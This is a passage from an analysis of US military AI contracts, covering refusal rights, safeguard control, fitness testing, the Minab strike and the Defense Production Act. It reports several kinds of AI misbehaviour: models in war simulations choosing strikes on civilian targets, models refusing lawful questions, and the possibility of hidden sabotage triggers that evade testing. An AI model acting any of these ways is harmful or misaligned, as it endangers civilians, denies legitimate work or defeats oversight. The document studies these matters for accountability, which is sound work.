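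GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, effective October 19, with formal rulemaking and another comment period to follow. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, described the changes since June and reported no return of the "any lawful" license or the ban on refusals. The law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause still overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service. GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts in a November 6 update.

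The final clause gives the agency most of the power to judge fitness. The government can run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. It can suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. The contractor must report within seven days any change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails or degrades its performance. These are sensible powers for a customer that wants to stop using a bad product, but they do little for a developer that wants a customer to stop using its model.

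### Clauses that bind without being written

A developer might negotiate a contract with no "any lawful use" clause and then worry that a court will add one. Courts do sometimes add missing clauses to federal contracts under the Christian doctrine, named for *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States*, a 1963 Court of Claims decision. The Army had canceled a contract to build 2,000 homes at Fort Polk, Louisiana, after deciding to deactivate the post. The contract had no termination for convenience clause, so the builder's side claimed the profits it would have made. The court held that military procurement regulations required the clause, so it applied even though the contract omitted it.

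Later courts have applied the doctrine to clauses that regulations require and that express a significant or deeply ingrained part of procurement policy. In 2018, for example, a federal appeals court used it to read bonding requirements into two Army construction contracts.

The "any lawful use" clause would probably fail this test today because it comes from an internal memo telling officials to add it, not from a published regulation. Federal law also generally requires agencies to seek public comment on purchasing policies that significantly affect contractors. The Department could fix that by putting the clause into its procurement regulation. It would still have to persuade a court that a term invented in 2026 is deeply ingrained, when the long-standing policy has been to accept the seller's customary license. A statute requiring the clause would make the government's case much stronger.

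GSA's clause comes closer because contracting officers must insert it in the contracts it covers. But it too is new, and it has not yet gone through formal rulemaking. Reading it into a contract would also harm a developer less than the March draft would have, assuming the license kept its June limits.

For developers, the doctrine mainly affects who can end the contract. A company that persuades a contracting officer to delete the termination for convenience clause probably gains nothing, because *Christian* concerned that very clause. The government can still terminate even if the contract doesn't say so, and no comparable rule gives the developer a right to terminate.

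### Other transaction agreements

Most of these default rules don't apply to other transaction agreements. The ordinary disputes statute generally doesn't govern them, and there is no mandatory clause for a court to read in under *Christian*. The developer has to negotiate who tests the model, who can change the work, whether supply continues during a dispute, and who can leave the agreement.

That can favor the developer. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has long used a model agreement that lets either side end a project, after consulting the other, if that side reasonably concludes that the results won't justify the resources. Ordinary contractors have no such right. A developer could ask for a similar right to leave if its tests show that the model is unfit for a planned use. The Department could equally ask for a term requiring the developer to keep supplying the model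 throughout a dispute.

A prototype agreement also gives the developer a second chance to refuse. If the project succeeds and the Department chose the developer competitively, the Department can usually award it a follow-on production contract without another competition. The Department decides whether the prototype succeeded, but the developer can decline the production work unless it has already agreed to do it. Anthropic's July 2025 award was a prototype agreement, so its terms determined whether the company had to keep supplying Claude under it.

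## What military AI contracts say about refusal

The Pentagon keeps most of its AI agreements secret, so the public knows only some of what these agreements let developers refuse. OpenAI has published extracts from its contract, reporters have obtained some of Google's terms, and a court order describes the usage policy under which the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon has released almost nothing about the agreements it announced with eight companies in May 2026.

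### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic told the court that its usage policy lists "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", according to the August order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The looser version for national security work permitted offensive cyber operations but still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, even if they were legal.

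The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, noted that Anthropic's original agreement had no "all lawful use" clause and that such explicit wording is unusual in defense contracts. The Department later asked for the clause, and the two sides argued over it by email. According to The Next Web (2026), Michael called Anthropic's limits "just not workable" and offered the company "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei replied that American law permits some domestic surveillance and that the Department's draft seemed to "completely remove" the limits.

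### Exceptions during an attack

A flat ban on autonomous weapons also prohibits systems that most people want, such as defenses against missiles that arrive too fast for a person to aim at each one. A contract can exempt such systems in advance, but only if both sides foresee the need. It can also let the customer request exceptions as needed, but then someone at the company has to answer each request.

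Michael told Pirate Wires that much of the negotiation consisted of going through scenarios one at a time. In one, hundreds of drones attack a sleeping base at night. People couldn't fight off that many, but an AI-guided laser could destroy them. He said Anthropic's team granted an exception for that case.

The argument about telephone calls came from another scenario, a missile attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic's spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft the company proposed would have allowed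 missile defense. Michael's later court declaration about calling Anthropic in real time fits the administration's account.

Nobody outside the room can be sure what Amodei said. Anthropic's claim about its drafts is easier to check, because the Department received them and could have pointed to any that left out missile defense. According to Albergotti, Amodei said again at the February 24 meeting that Claude could automate missile defense.

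That exemption would probably not have satisfied the Department anyway. A senior official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception", and Michael wrote to Amodei that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. Michael has a point, because a unit under rocket fire may want to destroy the launcher as well as the rockets, and lawyers could argue for weeks about whether that counts as defense.

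A contract could avoid the telephone call by letting a commander exceed the limits to stop an attack in progress and requiring the Department to notify the developer within, say, 72 hours. But the Department would decide what counted as an emergency, and a developer that couldn't read the Department's prompts would have to trust the notices. No public document shows that either side proposed this.

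### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the company's deal with the Department of War "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept. The day after reaching it, OpenAI explained the deal and published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores.

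The contract language is narrower than those red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from controlling autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, this clause doesn't stop the system from controlling it, and Directive 3000.09 does not rule out fully autonomous weapons. The limit on high-stakes decisions also covers only those that existing rules already reserve for a person.

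These terms still have some effect, because they make a breach of the directive a broken promise to OpenAI as well as an internal matter for the Department. The company also claims that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood in February 2026, so later changes would not loosen its limits. This matters now that Trump has ordered the Department to rewrite the directive. But the printed text gives a date only for the directive, in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, which a government lawyer could read as the policy in force on the day of use.

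The surveillance terms also began with a list of existing authorities and a ban on "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Department strengthened the terms on March 2. The Department may not "intentionally" use the system to conduct surveillance of Americans at home, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026), the earlier wording would have left location records, web browsing and financial data from brokers available. OpenAI also said that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement.

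The March amendment appears to go beyond existing law, because the ACLU and CDT found no statute that stops agencies from buying such data. Its weak points are the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", and the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". For example, an analyst who collects thousands of Americans' messages while studying a foreign network may not be deliberately tracking any of them.

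In September, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines. OpenAI has not published any contract language that imposes them without the qualifications.

### Who controls OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI relies less on these clauses than on its control of the system. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other protections around the model. It runs the model only in the cloud, can update the classifiers that watch for forbidden uses, and involves engineers and safety researchers with security clearances in the work. It also says it won't supply a model without safety training.

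Amodei criticized this in a February 27 memo to his staff, which The Information published the following week. He reportedly called the safeguards "safety theater" and much of the messaging from OpenAI and the Department "straight up lies". OpenAI had already answered much of the same charge in a defense it published before the memo leaked. It argued that other labs had weakened their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, while OpenAI could check for itself that nobody crossed its red lines.

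OpenAI's criticism of usage policies is fair, because Anthropic had only a contractual promise to rely on. But OpenAI's own safeguards depend on how much classified work its staff can see and how free they are to act on it. In March, The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had released only snippets of the deal, so its claims could not be verified. The published terms also don't specify who prevails if a classifier blocks a lawful request. OpenAI could cite the contract's reference to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and the Department could cite "all lawful purposes".

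The cloud rule has limits too. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. The argument seems right for a drone that must keep fighting after it loses its data link, but it is less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, or for a model on a distant server that picks targets for other machines to strike.

Contract papers that The Intercept obtained include a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" from the model, but OpenAI disputes having agreed to it. A separate paper, signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an amendment with the same number. OpenAI says it rejected the clause, which the Department had proposed in a draft, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to the reporter that the document containing the clause was the final contract,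 then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The episode shows that the Department wanted fewer refusals, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI promised them.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms, but it has not published a termination clause. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists the underlying 2025 award as a prototype other transaction agreement, so the ordinary rule that a contractor must keep working during a dispute would apply only if the two sides wrote it into the agreement. Nothing OpenAI has published gives it a right to end the contract because a lawful use turns out to be unsafe.

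### Google's agreement

Google agreed in late April 2026 to let the Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Google has not published the contract, and the details come mainly from a report by The Information that other outlets summarized. According to Tom's Hardware, the agreement says the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

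Another clause makes that wording hard to enforce. It denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company had accepted "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

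Turner's reading is probably right about lawful uses. If the Department decides that it has enough human oversight of a weapon, Google has no clear way to contest that decision. The no-veto clause covers only lawful operations, so it would not oblige Google to go along with an illegal one. The duty to adjust safety settings may matter more in practice, because it removes the kind of technical control that OpenAI's arrangement depends on.

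Google can still decline separate projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, it left a Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. Declining a project in advance is much easier than limiting a model that the Pentagon already has under a broad license.

### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1 the Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on its classified networks. SpaceX was on the list because it had merged with xAI, which makes the Grok models. The companies accepted "lawful operational use", and the Department did not release the contracts.

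Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Hegseth in July for the full text. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether the Department had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's February wording still applied. She also asked why the Department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

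The eight companies do different jobs, so a common standard is harder to interpret. Amazon Web Services and Oracle may mainly host other companies' models, so a refusal by one of them could mean withdrawing the servers. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it was unclear which products the contracts covered, and that Nvidia has released a family of open-source language models. If the Department holds a copy of one of these models, Nvidia could stop updating it but would have little practical way to take it back.

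The table compares what the companies can do. "Unknown" means that neither the published text nor press reports answer the question.

| Company and source | Restrict lawful uses by contract | Keep model-level refusals | Change safeguards | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, original terms (court record) | Yes, two uses | Probably, if trained into the model | Only by supplying a new model | Terms unknown; company offered a handover |
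| OpenAI (company's account and extracts) | Surveillance, partly; weapons, only where rules require human control | Yes, according to the company | Yes, "full discretion" | If the government breaks the terms |
| Google (press reports) | Wording on two uses, but no veto | Unknown | Must help adjust them on request | Unknown |
| SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle (announcement only) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

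### What a fitness clause would need

A contract whose only limit on use is the word "lawful" doesn't distinguish a model that misidentifies 1 vehicle in 1,000 from one that misidentifies 1 in 5, so long as the rules permit the use. The published part of OpenAI's contract comes closest to addressing the difference. It cites the directive's requirement of "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the Department uses AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, but it sets no passing score and doesn't name who decides whether a system passed. Warren asked how the Department checks the accuracy of AI-generated targeting information, and Office of Senator Warner (2026) criticized the January 9 strategy for neglecting legal oversight and meaningful testing.

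Suppose the Department wants a model to mark military vehicles in drone video so that an operator can decide whether to strike them. A useful clause would first define the task narrowly by specifying the type of camera, the altitude, the terrain, the weather, and how long the operator has to check each result. The Maven system became less accurate in snow, which shows why "identify vehicles" would be too broad.

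The clause would then describe the test. The footage should resemble what the unit will see, and the developer should not have trained the model on it. The test also needs enough trials. A model that makes no mistakes in 100 trials could still have a true error rate of about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a mistake.

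A single accuracy figure would also be misleading, because wrongly marking a civilian car and missing a tank have different consequences. Suppose the contract allows the model to mark 1 in 100 civilian vehicles by mistake and requires it to find 90 in 100 military vehicles. On a road with 990 civilian vehicles and 10 military ones, a model that just met both targets would mark about 10 civilian vehicles and 9 military ones, so more than half of the marked vehicles would be civilian. With 500 of each, it would mark 5 civilian vehicles and 450 military ones. The clause therefore has to state where the Department will use the model, as well as both error rates.

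Finally, someone has to certify the result. The Department and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude model before use, partly by comparing its answers with people's, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. Leaving the decision to the developer would not be much better. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products, and she favored independent assessment. A Department test office could do the job if it didn't answer to the unit that wants the model, and so could an outside laboratory with security clearances. The certificate should apply to only one version of the model, because Anthropic replaces a Claude model with a newly trained one instead of patching it.

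The clause would also have to bar the use until the model passes, or the test would be only advisory. The Department then could not use the model on the road until the test showed an acceptable error rate there, and the government's indemnity could cover the mistakes the model still made.

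## Who knows whether a model is fit for the use

Anthropic and the Department of War each knew things the other could not see. Anthropic had trained Claude and studied its mistakes, while the Department knew the missions and could test the model on them.

### What a developer sees

Before a release, a developer can test a model on thousands of problems, compare versions from different stages of training, and switch off safeguards to see how the model behaves without them. Amodei drew on this kind of knowledge when he warned the Department about Claude's limits.

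The developer knows much less about classified work. Anthropic can't read the Department's prompts, so it learns of a mistake there only if someone reports it. Apart from the argument over usage limits, its government customers had given it only positive feedback, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. This is good evidence that Claude did well at the jobs they gave it, but those jobs didn't include autonomous warfare, which the usage policy prohibited.

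A developer may also know little about a use it has always forbidden. The usage policy's phrase "has not been developed or is not ready" combines two claims. "Not ready" suggests that someone tried the task and the model did badly, while "not developed" may mean that nobody tried. Amodei's claim to know better would have been stronger if his public statement had given an error rate for any weapon.

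### How the Department tests

Before operational use, the Department and its cloud providers give each new Claude model prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its answers with people's and with baseline results. A developer can rarely make the comparison with people, though the comparison is less useful if the prompts don't closely match the mission. A deployed copy of Claude doesn't change on its own, despite the warning in Michael's memo that it could "degrade as new data is introduced". Training on new data would produce a new model, which the Department could test again.

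Autonomous weapons must also pass the reviews in Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second panel reviews the weapon before the military fields it, and on that panel the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers look for evidence that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it stops or asks for instructions when it can't finish an attack within its limits. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the Department must test it again.

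The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in urgent cases. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are exempt, as are some supervised defenses. Software that recommends targets to a person is not an autonomous weapon, so Maven doesn't need this approval. The reviewers are not independent of the people who want the weapon. Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic's limits, is the under secretary for research and engineering, so he would sit on the first panel. The rewrite Trump ordered in June could shorten the process further.

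The Pentagon's more independent check is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 to find out whether major weapons work in realistic conditions, and it reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, concluded that the Pentagon had "sharply curtailed" its testing of major weapons and its work on risks to civilians. They also questioned whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check companies' proprietary systems. The Department still knows its missions best, but it now has fewer people to check independently whether a system works.

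### Studies of models in simulated wars

Outside researchers can't test classified systems, so they test commercial models on simulated decisions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts with three models that are now several generations old. In each run, one model played six countries for 14 turns, and each country could take three actions a turn from a list of 30. Gemini 2.5 ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in 17 percent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and Llama 3.1 in 67 percent.

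These figures look less extreme when counted by action instead of by run. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, about 1.4 percent of the 252 actions allowed. That is still an appalling rate for an army. But the list labeled the targets, such as "refugee camp", so the simulation tested whether a model would choose to attack civilians, not whether it would mistake them for soldiers. Drinkall doesn't claim that the results predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

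*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a lawful recommendation in 92.0 percent of the situations that raised a legal constraint, and GPT-5.4 Pro did so in 88.5 percent. A small version of Llama did so in 31.0 percent, and in 7.5 percent after the researchers compressed it to run on limited hardware. The small models matter because a drone that loses its data link has to rely on a model that fits on board, although a weapons maker would probably train a specialized one. The scoring is a weakness because military law experts wrote the checklists, but the three AI models that applied them were also among the nine being tested.

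Models do better when they only have to recognize the correct rule. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 mostly small or older models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and the best scored 95.4 percent. A few models refused lawful questions about when troops may fire, which supports the Department's complaint that safety training can interfere with legitimate work.

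Two studies of nuclear crises suggest that a model's answer can depend on chance or on small changes in the situation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asking each question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. The questions have no correct answers, so these percentages are not error rates.

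In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 simulated crises. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three quarters of the games with one. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Twenty-one games are too few to establish how a model generally behaves, but they show why a tester who leaves out time pressure might approve the wrong model.

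The Department could answer that a trained officer will catch a model's mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) offers some support for this. In the study, 236 West Point cadets identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets were less prone to rely too much on the algorithm than 702 members of the public who had taken the same test. But the cadets were volunteers answering a short survey, not officers approving dozens of strikes a day. The paper also cites research in which people missed more of a system's errors when the system was consistently accurate. A better model's remaining mistakes could therefore be harder to catch.

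For surveillance, the most relevant evidence comes from Lermen, Paleka and colleagues' *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the identifying details from their profiles, and asked an AI agent to identify them. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. At the same rates, an agency that ran it on 100,000 accounts would correctly identify about 67,000 people and misidentify about 7,400. Lermen and colleagues caution that these profiles were easier to identify than most truly anonymous ones. The result supports both of Anthropic's worries about surveillance, that Claude would do it well and that it would include people the user never meant to watch.

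None of these researchers tested a model with the instructions, data and software that the Pentagon uses. Jensen and colleagues point out that a model set up this way can behave differently from the base model and needs its own independent evaluation. The studies are therefore good reasons to demand a test before deployment, but they can't show that Claude would fail one.

### The Minab school strike

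On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both sides of the debate over military AI cite the strike, but the public evidence about AI's role in it is limited.

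Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Its investigation, summarized in Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. They named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's headline overstates this, because the officials named AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon has not publicly endorsed their account. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

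Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Claude was reportedly running in Maven at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei had said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Court filings that month showed that the military had also used a version of xAI's Grok in Maven during the war. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final call on Minab, but that is not an official finding.

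Nobody has shown publicly whether a language model, image-recognition software or an old database entry put the school on the list. If the cause was an outdated record, even a model that read the record perfectly would have recommended the school, and the strike would be little evidence about Claude's reliability. But if Petraeus is right, a human decision-maker failed to stop it. *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence. The added AI checks could help if the problem was stale data, but they would add to the risk if the problem was too much trust in software.

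Evidence from earlier strikes is also limited. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) examined the military's early use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. The rise in deaths doesn't prove that the software caused it, since the number of strikes or the rules for approving them could have changed at the same time. But the rise still puts the burden of proof on officials who say that AI makes strikes more precise.

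### Unpredictability

Anthropic argued that Claude was too unpredictable to control a weapon. On May 19, when the Washington appeals court heard the company's challenge to its designation as a supply risk, two judges treated that unpredictability as a reason to distrust the company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas worrying that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". Sharon Swingle, representing the government, said Anthropic might have built restrictions into the software without the government's knowledge. The third judge, Karen Henderson, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". The court upheld the designation in September.

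The judges' concern is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. If nobody can predict what such models will do, replacing Claude with a competitor's model doesn't solve the problem. That unpredictability would also be a reason not to put any of them in charge of a weapon, which was Anthropic's point.

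But testers can't look for hidden sabotage the way they look for accidental errors. If a model mistakes 1 truck in 50 for a tank, a few hundred images will probably reveal the error. A restriction hidden behind a rare phrase might never show up in a million ordinary prompts. Testing can't fully remove the government's fear of sabotage, so the Department has to judge the supplier as well as the product. Henderson's question about evidence of malice is the right one for that judgment.

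Unpredictability also weakens Anthropic's claim to know better, because a developer that can't foresee what its model will do can't be sure the model would fail in a weapon. But a developer doesn't have to predict failure to judge a use unsafe, just as an engineer who can't tell whether a bridge will hold has enough reason not to certify it.

### A test that could settle it

The most convincing test would run the model on real missions without letting anyone act on its answers. In the example of vehicles in drone video, Claude would examine the same footage as the drone unit's analysts for several months. Investigators would later establish what each vehicle was, and the testers would compare the two error rates. Claude and the analysts would each need to judge roughly 880 vehicles for the testers to tell an error rate of 8 in 100 from one of 12 in 100 with the usual statistical confidence,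 and a hundred vehicles each would be too few.

Testers should run each case through the model several times, since its answers can vary, and include cases with old records and enemy decoys. They should also test the model together with the people who will use it, because a person who accepts every suggestion adds no protection.

A test's answer key can also be wrong. *MExAS* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, searched for every relevant document in a collection. When the researchers reviewed 1,000 results that the key had marked as wrong, 41.5 percent were the agents' mistakes and the rest were mistakes in the key. A military test has the same problem whenever nobody can return to the site to see what the missile hit.

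*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 paper, argues that no current method can verify whether a model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Even a good test would need an impossibly large sample to check for disasters that might happen once in a million decisions. Somebody then has to decide whether the lack of proof is a reason to wait. For weapons that can act without a person, the directive already requires the side that wants to use them to produce the evidence.

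Anthropic and the unit that wants the model both have a stake in the test result, and so do cloud providers, which earn money when the Department uses more AI. The Pentagon's test office has legal independence but may lack the staff. A nonprofit research center such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, which has long worked for that office, has experts with security clearances and no model to sell, though it depends on the Department for contracts. It would probably be best for the test office to direct the testing and such a center to carry it out. The developer would supply known failures, the Department would supply classified test cases, and both would agree on the passing score before anyone saw the results.

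## Whether the government can compel supply

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, is the main legal threat to a developer's freedom to decline. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth warned Amodei that the Department might use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two limits. Amodei called this warning and the threat to designate the company a supply chain risk "inherently contradictory", according to Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

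The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later took the same view, and treated Hegseth's proposal to use the Act as evidence that he did not really fear sabotage. The two threats aren't incompatible, since a government can badly need a product from a supplier it distrusts. But compulsion would do little to resolve that distrust, because the supplier would still train the next model and would now have a grievance.

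### How a priority order works

Title I of the Act gives the president two powers. Under one, the priorities power, officials can place a "rated" order, which a company must accept and fill ahead of its ordinary work. Commerce Department rules (15 CFR part 700, May 2025 text on CustomsMobile) require each order to state that it is for national defense and that the supplier must follow the rules. A company that willfully refuses a valid order commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

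Suppose Anthropic is short of computing power, and a bank and the Air Force each want a large batch of documents analyzed by Friday. A rated order would require Anthropic to do the Air Force's work first. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, says the government regularly uses this power for software and IT services. Nobody in the Anthropic dispute contested this power.

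Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a company may reject a rated order if the buyer can't or won't accept its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. It may also refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use, if it has sold none in the past two years. A developer could cite that rule to withhold a model it has never released. The company must not discriminate among customers, and the Commerce Department can direct it to accept the order anyway.

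The list doesn't include a seller's belief that its product is unsafe for the buyer's purpose. It also doesn't include fear of lawsuits, so a government offer to bear the liability would not change whether a company has to accept.

The president's other Title I power is allocation, which lets the government decide who gets a material or service. Rozenshtein notes that officials used it to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Under eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, a company must generally comply with every allocation order it receives.

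### Whether the powers are in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension to September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding bill (Congressional Record, 2026) then moved the date to December 11, and became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The president can therefore compel supply through December 11, 2026, but the power will lapse after that unless Congress acts again.

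Another short extension is plausible. In late November, lawmakers still had to pass full-year funding or a new stopgap by that same date, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A lapse could be long, though. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years. One lasted about a month or two in late 2025, and another ran from October 1990 to August 1991, through the whole Gulf War.

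Congress may also narrow the powers. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April. It would extend the Act for five years but allow Title I orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This restriction would be a modest obstacle in a dispute like Anthropic's, because presidents have wide discretion to declare national emergencies.

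### An order for Claude without its contractual limits

Hegseth's demand concerned the contract. The district court described the limits on the Department's use of Claude as "purely contractual", so an order could change the terms without changing the model. Suppose officials issue a rated order for the same Claude Gov models on terms that allow every lawful use, and Anthropic rejects it because the Department won't meet its regular terms of sale.

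The ordinary meaning of those words helps Anthropic. Its customers agree to a usage policy when they buy, and every version that applied to the Department contained the two limits. The Act also bars suppliers from imposing "different terms and conditions" on rated orders than on comparable orders, according to FindLaw's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*. This suggests that Congress meant to give rated buyers priority on the seller's usual terms.

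The government can answer that "terms of sale or payment" covers matters like price, credit and delivery, not how the buyer later uses the product. If a usage policy counted as a term of sale, any supplier could avoid the Act by adopting one. A steel company in 1951, for example, could have refused tank orders by printing "not for use in tanks" on its invoices. Government lawyers could add that Anthropic had already loosened its policy for the Department, so the terms were negotiable.

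The steel example is the government's best argument, but a court could answer it by honoring only the usage limits that a seller had consistently applied before the government issued any order. Anthropic's two limits would probably pass that test, since the company had relaxed many other terms for the Department but never those.

Anthropic could also argue that it doesn't supply the item. On this view, Rozenshtein explains, the restrictions are part of the service, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude without them to anyone. The government would reply that the model has the same weights and abilities with or without the restrictions. The court's finding helps the government, because a limit that exists only on paper is hard to describe as a feature of the product.

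Even if Anthropic won both arguments, Commerce could direct it to accept the order. The dispute would then depend on the statute, which lets the president require performance from anyone he finds capable of it. Anthropic might argue that Claude isn't capable of running an autonomous weapon reliably. But an order for access to a model requires the company only to provide access, which it plainly can do. Anthropic's safety determination would be more relevant if the order required a level of accuracy that the model couldn't reach.

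The government might rely on allocation instead, because the Act allows the president to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has analyzed how the Act applies to AI, said neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein, who cites Bullock, thinks the Act's broad language arguably favors the government.

Commerce's own rules support the opposite conclusion, because they reserve allocation for cases where rated orders can't meet defense needs because supply is short, or would badly disrupt the civilian economy. In February the Department had as much of Claude as it wanted and lacked only permission for two uses. The Congressional Research Service also describes a finding of scarcity as a condition for any use of Title I. That seems too broad, since the statute requires the finding only when the government controls the general distribution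 of a material in the marketplace. An order aimed at one company's contract might not control general distribution.

### An order to retrain the model

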